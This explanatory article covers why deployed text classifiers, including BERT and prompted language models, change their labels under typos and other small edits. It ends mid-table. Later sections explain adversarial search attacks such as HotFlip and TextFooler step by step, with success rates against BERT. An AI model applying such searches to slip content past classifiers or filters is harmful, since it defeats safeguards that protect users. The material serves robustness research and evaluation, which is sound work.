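# Why deployed text classifiers fail on slightly altered inputs, and how users and hardware affect their reliability

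## What does a text classifier compute, and what counts as a small change to its input?

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of writing one label from a list. Mail services use classifiers to filter spam, forums to find abusive comments, and companies to send customers' messages to the right department. Most classifiers today are neural networks. They turn the text into numbers, compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score.

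A classifier that does well on its test can still change its answer when the text changes in a way that a human reader would hardly notice. How often this happens depends partly on the person and the device that produce the text. The machine that runs the model can also change the answer, even when the text stays the same. Following one message through the program shows where such changes enter.

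### From a message to an action

Suppose a customer writes to a shop, "My card shows two payments for one order." The shop's classifier labels each message as billing, technical or cancellation. A tokenizer first cuts the message's string of characters into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The standard example of such a system is Google's BERT network, which has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018).

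The network then replaces each token number with a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT, and passes the vectors through twelve layers. Each layer updates every vector using information from the others, so the vector for "payments" comes to depend on "two" and "card". BERT places a special marker in front of the text, and the marker's final vector represents the whole message. The classification head multiplies that vector by a table of weights with one row per label, which gives one raw score, or logit, for each label. Three labels need 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, a small number compared with the network's 110 million.

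Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. For K labels with logits z_1 to z_K, the probability of label k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose the logits for the customer's message are 3.0 for billing, 1.5 for technical and −0.5 for cancellation (all numbers in this example are invented). Their exponentials are 20.09, 4.48 and 0.61, which sum to 25.17. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. The classifier returns "billing", and its confidence, the probability of the label it returns, is 0.80. The formula does not guarantee that four in five answers with this confidence are correct, a property called calibration.

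The margin is the gap between the scores of the two leading labels, which is 1.5 in logits or 0.62 in probabilities. It measures how much the scores must change before the label does. If an edit shifts every logit by less than 0.75, half the logit margin, "billing" will remain the top label.

Hugging Face, whose software many developers use to run such models, gives a real example in its tutorial *Behind the pipeline*. The sentence "I hate this so much!" becomes eight token numbers, including two that mark the start and end. A small sentiment classifier gives it logits of 4.17 for negative and −3.35 for positive, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.9995 and 0.0005.

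Ordinary software then handles the result, usually by comparing the confidence with a threshold. Dialogflow, Google's service for building chatbots, accepts the highest-scoring intent (its word for a label) if the score reaches the threshold and otherwise uses a fallback, according to Google Cloud's *Intent matching*. The contact-centre vendor NICE sets its default threshold at 0.4, according to its *Fallback and Safety Nets*. With softmax probabilities over three labels, that threshold would reject very few inputs, because the top label's probability is always at least one third.

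An edit can change how the shop handles a message without changing its label. Suppose the shop's threshold is 0.70, and the original message goes straight to the billing department. If the customer types "paymnets" instead, the logits become 2.2, 1.7 and −0.5, which give probabilities of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04. The label is still "billing", but 0.60 is below the threshold, so the message waits for an employee to read it.

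### Other ways to score a label

BERT with a classification head is an encoder, a network that reads the whole text at once and summarises it in vectors. Developers fine-tune encoders by continuing to train a general-purpose network on labelled examples of their own task. Two other designs compute labels differently from encoders, and typos affect their calculations differently too.

A language model can classify text by filling in a missing word. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, appended an unfinished sentence to a restaurant review, "All in all, it was ___", and assigned a word to each star rating: terrible, bad, okay, good, great. The model scores each of the five words, and a softmax over those scores gives the label probabilities. The added sentence is part of the input, although the reviewer never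 sees it, and its wording affects accuracy. On a news dataset, with no training examples, the model averaged 69.5% accuracy across different patterns of added text and reached 79.4% with the best one.

Asking a chatbot for a label works in a similar way, but the user may have no comparable margin or confidence to inspect. Valdes Gonzalez (2026) notes in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* that commercial interfaces often return only the chosen label or the provider's own score.

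The remaining design turns the question round and asks how likely the text is, given the label. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, illustrate it with the film review "A three-hour cinema master class." A model of the usual kind compares "It was great" with "It was terrible" as continuations of the review. Theirs compares the probability of the review itself after each of the two phrases. Bayes' rule connects the two views:

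P(label | text) = P(text | label) × P(label) / P(text)

The denominator is the same for every label, so the classifier can ignore it and choose the label with the largest numerator. The probability of the text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so every word affects the result. A misspelt word will usually make the text less likely under all labels, and the prediction changes only if the misspelling lowers the leading label's score much more than a rival's. This design also needs more compute. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative or Discriminative?* that it takes one pass through the network per label, while a model that predicts the label at the end of the text takes a single pass.

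Encoders are still a sensible choice for classifying text into a fixed list of labels. Valdes Gonzalez compared three fine-tuned encoders with two prompted large language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, on four English benchmarks. On news topics, the best encoder scored 94.6 and the best prompted model 91.4 (macro F1, an accuracy-like score that weights all labels equally). The encoders also did better on encyclopedia categories, matched the prompted models on short film reviews, and scored less than two points lower on long ones. Classifying a million news items cost about 6 to 10 dollars with an encoder and 276 to 1,272 dollars with a prompted model. *NeoMME* (2026) cites a comparison, matched for model size and training data, in which encoders did better at classification and text-generating models did better at generation.

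### What test accuracy estimates

Developers evaluate all these designs the same way. They set aside some labelled examples before training, then measure the share that the trained classifier labels correctly. If those examples are a random sample from some source, this share estimates the probability that the classifier will label the next example from that source correctly. The estimate can be quite precise. With 94.6% correct on 3,800 test items, the size of the news test above, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.7 percentage points.

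A test score is precise only about messages from the same source as the test set. Suppose two classifiers agree on every correctly spelled message, but the second answers "technical" whenever a message contains a misspelling. On a test set without misspellings, their scores are identical. If 2% of the test messages contain one, the second classifier's score can be at most two percentage points lower, even if it gets every misspelled message wrong. The score therefore can't distinguish a classifier with a minor weakness from one that fails completely on a rare kind of text, and copies of the test messages with typos added may be that kind of text.

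A better test score also doesn't guarantee a better score on altered copies of the test. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, trained several models to sort questions by type. RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, scored 93.1 on the original test questions, and the older ELMo, which builds its word vectors from characters, scored 84.8. With one stray letter inserted into each question, ELMo scored slightly higher than RoBERTa, 80.4 to 79.2.

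### Kinds of small change

A small change, or perturbation, is an edit that leaves the correct label unchanged for a human reader. One way to sort these edits is by the level of text they change.

| Level | Typical edits | The customer's message afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Character | missing, extra, swapped or neighbouring-key letters | My card shows two paymnets for one order. |
| Word | synonym, repeated word, wrong verb form | My card shows two charges for one order. |
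| Sentence | rewording, an added greeting or remark | I placed one order, so why are there two payments on my card? |
| Formatting | capitals, spacing, punctuation, line breaks | MY CARD SHOWS TWO PAYMENTS FOR ONE ORDER |

The borders are loose. Moradi and Samwald, for instance, count a change of capitals as a character edit.

Small changes can also be classified by origin. Natural noise consists of accidental errors, such as typos made in a hurry or speech-recognition errors. A worst-case edit comes from a search, in which a person or program tries many variants and keeps one that changes the prediction. Both can produce the same string, such as "Paymnets", and the classifier then computes the same logits. The origin still determines which statistic is appropriate. An average over the errors that people actually make is suitable for natural noise, but not for a search, where one variant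 that changes the prediction is enough.

Most experiments on noise use a program to make random edits as a stand-in for the first kind of change. Like typing errors, these edits are not chosen to fool the classifier, but typists do not make errors at random positions.

### Three measures on ten messages

Accuracy under noise is the share of messages the classifier labels correctly after each has received a random edit drawn from a noise model. Worst-case accuracy is the share of messages it labels correctly both unedited and under every edit in an allowed set. Flip rate is the share of messages whose predicted label changes after an edit, whether or not either label is correct.

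The example below uses ten messages to the shop. The allowed edits are all swaps of two neighbouring letters that don't change the correct label. The fourth column shows the prediction after one randomly chosen allowed swap.

| Message | Correct label | Prediction, original | Prediction, one random swap | Right for every allowed swap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | billing | billing | billing | yes |
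| 2 | billing | billing | billing | yes |
| 3 | billing | billing | technical | no |
| 4 | billing | billing | billing | no |
| 5 | technical | technical | technical | yes |
| 6 | technical | technical | technical | no |
| 7 | technical | technical | billing | no |
| 8 | cancellation | cancellation | cancellation | yes |
| 9 | cancellation | cancellation | cancellation | no |
| 10 | cancellation | billing | cancellation | no |

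Ordinary test accuracy is 90%, since the classifier labels 9 of the 10 messages correctly. Accuracy under noise is 80%, because the noise makes the classifier mislabel messages 3 and 7 but happens to correct its label for message 10. The flip rate is 30%, since those three messages change label. Worst-case accuracy is 40%, because only messages 1, 2, 5 and 8 are still labeled correctly under every swap.

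Accuracy fell by ten points, while three customers in ten got a different answer. The fall in accuracy equals the flips from right to wrong minus the flips from wrong to right, and it doesn't include flips from one wrong label to another. Flip rate also needs no correct labels, so a company can measure it on yesterday's messages. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) apply the same count to unedited text when only the serving context changes, meaning the device, number format and other conditions under which the model runs.

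Worst-case accuracy can be hard to measure because a long message may have too many allowed edits to try them all. A search that stops early can miss an edit that causes an error, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. Min and colleagues use "worst-case accuracy" differently, to mean the lowest result across different label wordings and random seeds, with the text to classify unchanged.

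### When the correct label does not survive

All three measures assume that the edit did not change the correct answer. This is usually true for a swapped letter in a long word. In other cases the edit can change the correct answer, and the test may then count a classifier's correct output as an error.

Whether an edit is small depends on the classifier's list of labels as well as on the text. For example, if the labels are departments, deleting "not" from "The refund has not arrived" doesn't change the correct label, because the message still belongs to billing. If the labels are "complaint" and "no complaint", the same edit probably does change the correct label, so a classifier that still outputs "complaint" is probably wrong.

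Synonyms raise the same difficulty when they differ in strength. "I am disappointed by the delay" and "I am disgusted by the delay" are both negative, but on a five-point scale the second may have moved from negative to very negative. With finer labels, fewer substitutions leave the correct label unchanged. Automatic synonym lists can also supply words that don't fit the phrase, as in one of the edits by Moradi and Samwald, which turns "precious stone" into "valued rock".

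A typo that forms another real word is the most awkward case. Suppose a customer means to write "I can not log in" but types "I can now log in". She still cannot log in, so a test based on her intention would keep the label "technical". But a reader who saw only the message would think the problem was solved. The definition above depends on how a reader understands the message, so this edit does not count as small, even though the typo is a natural one. If she had added "please help, I have tried all morning", most readers would have noticed the mistake, and the edit would have counted as small.

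Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to judge edited texts. For edits that should be harmless (character changes, repeated words, wrong verb forms and tenses), the participants found 94% of the texts understandable and unchanged in meaning. Of the texts with deleted words, synonyms, negation or altered word order, only 39% still fitted their label, 12% made sense but needed a different label, and 49% no longer made sense. The participants could see the original text, which makes a garbled sentence easier to understand, so the 94% is probably an overestimate.

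Even at face value, it leaves 6% of the supposedly safe edits in doubt, so a drop of a few points on automatically edited text could come from edits that changed the meaning. The risk is greater when a program searches for edits that change the prediction. A good classifier responds to changes in meaning, so the search tends to find edits that caused them. Moradi and Samwald therefore had annotators check the texts edited by deletion, negation and synonyms by hand, at about a minute each, until they had 200 usable ones per dataset.

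## How much accuracy do ordinary typing errors cost?

How much accuracy a classifier loses to typing errors depends first on how many errors people leave in the text they send. Typing researchers measure this with the uncorrected error rate. They ask volunteers to copy a sentence, count the single-character edits needed to turn each volunteer's text into the original, and divide by the length of the longer text. Mistakes that volunteers fix before submitting do not count.

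Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, recorded 168,960 volunteers, nearly all using desktop or laptop keyboards, as each copied 15 English sentences. They cite older experiments in which typists who typed quickly without correcting anything had error rates of 1.0% to 3.2%. Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019), in *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, gave much the same test to 37,370 phone users, whose uncorrected error rate was 2.3%.

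At an error rate of 2.3%, the customer's 41-character message "My card shows two payments for one order." would contain about one wrong character on average. But errors cluster, because a skipped word counts once for every letter in it and some people type far worse than others, so many messages would contain no errors.

Neither sample represents customers in general. The volunteers came to a typing-test website, were about 24 years old on average, and copied sentences instead of composing their own. Both teams also excluded anyone with an error rate above 25%. People may leave more errors when they write their own messages. Palin and colleagues cite a 28-day field study in which phone users left about two uncorrected words in every 34 keystrokes, but it had only 12 participants, too few to settle the question.

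### How programs imitate a typist

Researchers use programs to add typos because labelled text with natural errors is scarce. The simplest programs pick a random word and a position in it, then insert, delete, replace or swap a letter there.

Small choices in such a program affect the result. In *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions*, Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2020) never altered stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of". Every error therefore fell on a word that was more likely to matter, whereas real typists misspell stop words too. They also found that editing the words that had most influenced the classifier usually lowered accuracy more than random edits did.

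Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program called MulTypo that tries to put errors where typists make them. It works in four steps:

1. It multiplies the number of words by a chosen typo rate and rounds the result, which gives the number of typos.
2. It draws a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, because longer words attract more typos.
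3. It draws a position in the word, favouring the middle and the end.
4. It replaces the letter there with one from a neighbouring key, inserts an extra letter, deletes one, or swaps two adjacent letters that different hands type.

After each typo, the program halves that word's weight for later draws. It does not alter numbers, including number words. The customer's message has eight words, so a rate of 10% gives one typo. "Two" and "one" are exempt, which leaves six words. "Payments" has four times as many letters as "My" and is therefore twice as likely to receive the typo (23% against 11%). A uniform draw would give each of the six words a 17% chance.

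MulTypo's typo rate is per word, while the error rates in the typing studies are per character. If errors fell independently on 2.3% of characters, 11% of five-letter words would contain at least one (1 − 0.977⁵ ≈ 0.11). Real errors cluster, so the true share is probably lower. MulTypo's 10% setting is a reasonable match for quick typing on a phone. Its other two settings, 40% and 70%, are far above what was typical for Palin's volunteers.

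Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language whether the typos in edited sentences looked natural. On average, English readers judged the typos natural in 10.0 of the 15 sentences edited by MulTypo, and in 4.8 of the 15 edited by a simpler program that ignored keyboard layout. Arabic readers slightly preferred the simpler program, though that difference could be due to chance.

Whether more natural typos changed the measured accuracy depended on the task. The team tested one Gemma model, from Google's family of open models, on MulTypo's typos, keyboard-blind typos and edits taken from Wikipedia's history. With one typo per ten words, its accuracy at labelling pairs of sentences stayed between 55.8% and 57.7% for all three. On school mathematics, it scored 46.9% with keyboard-blind typos and 53.8% with MulTypo's, and at the 70% setting the scores were 12.0% and 38.8%. The team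 attributes the difference to realistic typos in the models' training text. MulTypo also leaves numbers unchanged, which may have helped on mathematics if the keyboard-blind program altered them.

### Losses across tasks and languages

The main experiment covered 18 open language models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, each with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The typos were in the test items, not in the instructions around them.

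The task closest to ordinary text classification was XNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With one typo per ten words, the Qwen models' average score barely changed, and the OLMo models lost fewer than ten points even at the 70% setting. But guessing among three labels gives 33%, and the Gemma model above scored only about 56%. A model that starts so close to guessing cannot lose many points, so these small drops are weak evidence that typos are harmless to better classifiers.

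Accuracy fell more on other tasks. The Qwen models dropped from just over 50% to about 45% on multiple-choice questions about a passage at the 10% setting, and from about 40% to 27% on school mathematics at the 70% setting. A misread word in a mathematics problem can make every later step wrong, whereas a classifier may be able to use the same evidence from another part of the sentence.

Two common ways of improving a prompted model did not reduce the accuracy lost to typos. Instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow requests, raised scores on clean text, but the tuned models often lost at least as much as the untuned ones when the text had typos. Adding up to five worked examples to the prompt barely changed the gap between clean and misspelt text.

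The loss varied widely by language. At the 10% setting, averaged over tasks, the Qwen models lost 5.6% of their English score and 17.5% of their Bengali score. Gemma's English score rose by 2%, which suggests how noisy these averages are, while its Bengali score fell by 10.6% and its Russian score by 11.9%. Russian is well represented in training text, so Zhao and colleagues suspect that an unfamiliar script matters as well as a shortage of data. The Qwen models, however, lost less on Russian (4.7%) than on English. OLMo lost only 5.9% on Bengali, but its clean score there was just 20.3, so again it had little room to fall.

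MulTypo assumes a physical keyboard and an alphabetic script. Phone autocorrect, dialect spellings and dictation produce different errors. The program also does not model the intermediate step people use to type Chinese.

### Losses in encoders of the BERT period

Earlier experiments on fine-tuned classifiers found much larger losses. Moradi and Samwald tested BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo on five tasks, including sorting questions by type and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They trained the models on clean text and then made one edit to each test item. The table gives three of the models' scores on the question-sorting task.

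| Edit to each question | BERT | RoBERTa | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| Two letters swapped | 76.5 | 76.7 | 75.6 |
| Common misspelling | 58.4 | 60.5 | 61.9 |
| Capitals changed in one word | 78.3 | 78.9 | 80.8 |
| Word repeated | 89.3 | 88.7 | 82.8 |
| Singular verb for plural, or the reverse | 88.2 | 89.5 | 83.6 |
| Neighbouring words reordered | 74.5 | 78.5 | 62.9 |

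Errors inside a word reduced accuracy far more than a repeated word or a wrong verb form. The most harmful edit, which was also among the most natural, replaced a word with a misspelling from Wikipedia's list of common ones, such as "florescent" for "fluorescent". Such lists contain mostly longer words, which tend to carry the meaning of a question, and this may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

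BERT lost an average of 15.8 points on the questions and 17.4 on the reviews across seven kinds of character edit. With up to four edits per question, its loss grew only to 18.3 points, so a single edit would probably have been enough to cause most of those errors. XLNet did best with reordered words, scoring 83.1, possibly because it was trained to predict words in many different orders.

These figures are for text in which every item contains an edit. A company's classifier loses less accuracy overall because many messages arrive without errors, but the added misclassifications all affect customers who make typos.

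### Missing punctuation and stop words

Software can alter a message too. Many companies clean text before classifying it, and the cleaning code may change after the classifier has been trained. In *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms*, Miyajiwala, Ladkat and colleagues (2022) tested such mismatches on BERT and two older kinds of network by training each model on raw text and testing it on cleaned text. The basic cleaning removed punctuation and stray single letters, wrote out contractions such as "can't", and put everything in lower case. A second version of the experiment also removed stop words. The results for BERT were as follows.

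| Test set | Raw text | After basic cleaning | Stop words also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 91.1 | 90.0 | 81.8 |
| Questions, six labels | 97.2 | 93.0 | 48.8 |
| Tweets, three labels | 68.3 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| BBC news, five labels | 98.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |

Basic cleaning lowered accuracy by one to four points. Removing stop words made accuracy on questions collapse, but this is weak evidence about the effect of small changes, because the questions average ten tokens and only about two remained. Standard stop-word lists include "who", "where" and "how", which show whether a question asks for a person, a place or a number, so a human reader would often fail without them too.

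The opposite mismatch, training on cleaned text and testing on raw text, hardly affected BERT on three of the test sets. On the questions, however, its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 86.4% even when the training text had only basic cleaning. A developer who cleans the training data but not the incoming messages can therefore reduce accuracy as much as some typos do.

These results also cast doubt on the size of the losses Moradi and Samwald reported. On film reviews, BERT lost nine points when Miyajiwala and colleagues removed nearly half of all tokens, but Moradi and Samwald's larger BERT lost 18.5 when they deleted one word per review. They scored the deletions on 200 hand-checked reviews and compared the result with the score on the full test set, so the choice of reviews could explain some of the gap. But a similar gap appears on questions, where they used every test item. Their BERT lost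 12 points when they changed the capitals in one word of a question, while Miyajiwala's BERT lost four when whole questions were put in lower case and stripped of punctuation. The two teams used different versions of BERT and different label lists, and an oddly capitalised word may be harder for a model to handle than a lower-case sentence. Even so, losses of 12 to 18 points from one edit seem to be at the high end for a fine-tuned encoder.

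### Forty-one models sort requests to a voice assistant

More recently, *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 language models whose weights anyone can download. The models have between 135 million and 9 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on one graphics card. Each prompt gave the model one request and a list of 60 intents, such as setting an alarm or playing music, and the model had to write the name of the right intent. The 500 requests came from MASSIVE, a collection of voice-assistant commands that average about seven words.

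The team altered the requests in four ways: adding random typos, converting to lower case, removing punctuation, and swapping neighbouring words. They focused on the 28 models that got more than 30% of the clean requests right, since the others were too inaccurate for a loss to mean much. Removing punctuation changed accuracy by about a quarter of a point on average and by less than two points for any model. Swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average and by 6.4 at most. Converting to lower case did not change accuracy for any of the 28 models, which suggests that the requests were already in lower case. If so, the test does not show that capitals are unimportant.

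Typos did by far the most damage, though the loss varied widely between models. Ganesh and colleagues report accuracy losses of 1.3 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 6.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 11.7 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and 25.9 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy of all 41 models, 71.8%, but lost nine times as much as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They therefore conclude that clean accuracy does not predict robustness to typos, and recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct where typos are common.

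The paper describes the four losses as percentage points, but they are probably percentages of the clean score, and this distinction affects the recommendation. With 500 requests, each one is worth 0.2 points, so any difference between two scores must be an even number of tenths. All four losses are odd numbers of tenths. They fit relative losses instead. For example, a drop of 8.4 points from a score of 71.8 is a loss of 11.7%, and the other three work out the same way.

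| Model | Clean accuracy | Reported loss | Accuracy with typos, if the loss is in points | Accuracy with typos, if the loss is relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4 | 1.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2 | 6.9 | 57.3 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8 | 11.7 | 60.1 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8 | 25.9 | 25.9 | 38.4 |

If the losses are in percentage points, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct overtakes Qwen2-7B-Instruct on misspelt requests. If they are relative to each model's clean score, Qwen2-7B-Instruct still labels more of those requests correctly, and a company whose users make many typos would do better to choose it despite its larger loss. In both cases, the model with the best clean score is not the one that typos affect least.

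Chance adds uncertainty, because the team drew the typos only once. If typos change 50 of a model's 500 answers between right and wrong, the net loss has a 95% margin of error of nearly three points. With another set of typos, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct might therefore lose nothing, or it might lose three or four points. It also had the smallest loss of the 28 models, and the best of many noisy results is usually partly luck. The gap between this model and Qwen2-7B-Instruct is probably too large for chance alone to explain.

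Some of the errors may come from the answer format. Unlike an encoder with a classification head, the model generated free text, and an answer that matched no label counted as wrong even if the model had interpreted the request correctly. Each model could also output only 20 tokens. DeepSeek's distilled models write out their reasoning first, and the smallest scored zero on clean requests because it ran out of tokens before answering. The larger one in the table may have run out more often when a typo lengthened its reasoning.

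The paper does not state how many typos its program added to each request, so its accuracy losses cannot be compared with those at MulTypo's 10% setting or matched to the error rates of real typists. The 500 requests were the first in the test file, not a random sample, and all were in English.

### Do newer and larger models lose less?

Within a model family, larger models usually lose a smaller share of their score. The table shows the losses that Zhao and colleagues measured at one typo per ten words, averaged over tasks and languages. The losses in points are calculated from their scores.

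| Family (parameters in billions) | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (1, 4, 12) | 9.9%, or 2.4 points | 5.7%, or 2.9 points | 3.7%, or 2.3 points |
| OLMo (1, 7, 13) | 9.5%, or 1.7 points | 7.9%, or 2.5 points | 4.3%, or 1.7 points |
| Qwen (1.7, 4, 8) | 5.7%, or 1.7 points | 8.2%, or 4.0 points | 5.7%, or 2.9 points |

For Gemma and OLMo, the percentage of the score lost to typos falls steadily as models get larger. The smallest and largest models in each of these families lose almost the same number of points, but the largest start from much higher scores. The largest Gemma loses about 2.3 points from a score of 61, and the smallest loses about as many from 24. These similar losses do not prove that size makes no difference, because a weak model has fewer correct answers for a typo to spoil. For a company, the practical result is that the largest model in each family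 scored highest both with and without typos.

The Qwen family does not follow the pattern on either measure, because its middle model loses the most. The families differ in training text as well as size. Gemma and Qwen were trained on text in many languages, while OLMo was trained mainly on English, and these averages cover up to twelve languages.

The evidence that newer models do better is weaker, since it rests on one pair of models and one draw of typos. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded Qwen2-7B-Instruct and has the same number of parameters, so size does not explain the difference in their losses. The difference could come from more training text, different training text or different instruction tuning. Among older models, ELMo came before BERT and RoBERTa and is much smaller, but it lost only about half as much to character edits when Moradi and Samwald tested it on questions, probably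 because it builds its word vectors from characters.

BERT's loss of about 16 points can't be compared directly with the smaller losses of recent language models, because almost everything differed between the experiments. BERT had learned one task from clean examples, while the recent models worked from a prompt. The texts, the labels and the programs that added errors also differed. Scores on clean text were above 90% for BERT but below 72% for every model on the voice-assistant requests. Neither of the two recent experiments tested models with more than 13 billion parameters, so they cannot show how the much larger commercial models handle typos.

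Separating the effect of model size from that of training data would require models of several sizes trained on the same text. Ganesh and colleagues tested three such models, from the Pythia series, among their 41. None of the three labelled more than 10% of the clean requests correctly, which left too few correct answers to measure how much typos reduce accuracy.

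## How few edits does a deliberate search need to change the answer?

A classifier that loses only a point or two of accuracy to random typos can still be easy to mislead on purpose, because a search only has to find one harmful edit among many.

Suppose a message allows 100 different single typos, and each has a 0.5% chance of changing the label. A typo drawn at random then changes the label of one message in 200, so accuracy under noise falls by half a point at most. If the 100 outcomes were independent, the chance that none of them changes the label would be 0.995^100, about 61%. The chance that at least one does would be

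1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39

A search through all 100 typos would therefore succeed on about 39% of messages.

The independence assumption is only an illustration, because all 100 typos alter the same message. If the classifier's margin on that message is wide, probably none of them changes the label, and if it is narrow, many do. The same 0.5% average can therefore hide very different worst cases. If one message in 200 changes label under every typo and the rest never do, a search succeeds on 0.5% of messages. If half of all messages have exactly one harmful typo, it succeeds on 50%. Random typos change 0.5% of labels in both cases, so only a search can tell them apart. A typo search in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) changed a fine-tuned classifier's answer on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese items with one typo, 59% with two and 77.5% with three.

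Most messages allow far more than 100 edits. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to count them. The customer's message about two payments has 41 characters and 42 gaps where a new character could go, so there are 83 places to edit. Each place allows 28 options (26 letters, a space or deletion), so at most 83 × 28 = 2,324 texts lie one edit away. A second edit multiplies that by up to 2,380, for a maximum of about 5.5 million texts. Running the classifier on all of them would be slow, so practical searches try only the most promising edits.

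### How the searches work

An early method of this kind, by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, needs access to the classifier's weights. It uses the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. The classifier in their experiment read text as characters, each represented by a list of zeros with a single 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1 from one place to another, and calculus gives an estimate of the effect on the loss J:

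estimated rise in loss = ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

Here x_a and x_b are the list entries for the old and the new character. One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every possible replacement at every position. At each step, the program keeps the ten most promising edited texts and continues from those. It rejects any edit that produces another known word, because such an edit is more likely to change the meaning.

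Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG News, a public collection of short news items on four topics. Their classifier labelled 91.7% of the unedited test items correctly. HotFlip changed the label of 98.2% of the items it attacked, which leaves an accuracy below 2%. In a separate run on a tenth of the test set, HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters and changed 4.2% on average. Sometimes changing one character was enough, as when replacing "mood" with "mooP" in a story about an anniversary in Soweto changed the label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Science/Technology", with 95%.

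People who call a commercial classifier over the internet can't see its weights, but they may be able to see its scores. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, wrote a program for that situation, called TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms:

1. It deletes each word in turn, notes how far the correct label's score falls, and ranks the words by this influence.
2. It takes the most influential word, skipping stop words, and looks up as many as 50 words with similar vectors.
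3. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech or that make the whole sentence too dissimilar from the original, according to a separate network that compares sentences.
4. It runs the classifier on the remaining candidates. If any of them changes the label, it returns the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word.

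The team attacked 1,000 texts from each of five classification test sets. These are the results for BERT.

| Test set | Average words per text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Classifier runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
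| Long film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Real or fake news articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

Changing 16.7% of the words in a film-review sentence alters about three words, but changing 11.7% of the words in a news article alters about 100, which few readers would call a small change.

The ranking in step 1 accounts for much of the drop in accuracy. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still labelled 68.3% of the film-review sentences and 80.8% of the news items correctly. The program still searched for the most harmful synonym for each word, so picking the synonyms at random too would presumably have reduced accuracy less.

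Changing one word is sometimes enough. In *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers* (MIT thesis, 2023), Xu replaced a single word per sentence, choosing from words that are unusually effective at changing labels, and reports about the same success rate as methods that replace several. According to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), researchers have also applied such searches to other systems, using HotFlip to write passages that rank highly in search results and synonym replacement to attack ranking models.

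### Did the edits keep the correct label?

Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers judge each of 100 edited film-review sentences. The judges gave the edited and original versions the same label in 92% of cases. They also rated each pair as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar, and the ratings averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar).

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) considered the word "similar" too lenient, since people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ. They instead asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and set 4 as the minimum acceptable score. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and edits by GeneticAttack, an older program that also swaps synonyms, averaged 2.70.

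One of TextFooler's edits turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, and many readers would have done the same. Judges could tell real sentences from edited ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In half of TextFooler's edits, a grammar checker found more errors after the edit than before.

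Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules. They required replacement words and whole sentences to be much more similar to the originals and rejected edits that introduced a grammatical error. The table compares the two versions as attacks on BERT. The success rate is the share of correctly labelled texts for which the search finds an edit that changes the label.

| Test set | Success, original rules | Success, strict rules | Meaning rating, original rules | Meaning rating, strict rules |
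|---|---|---|---|---|
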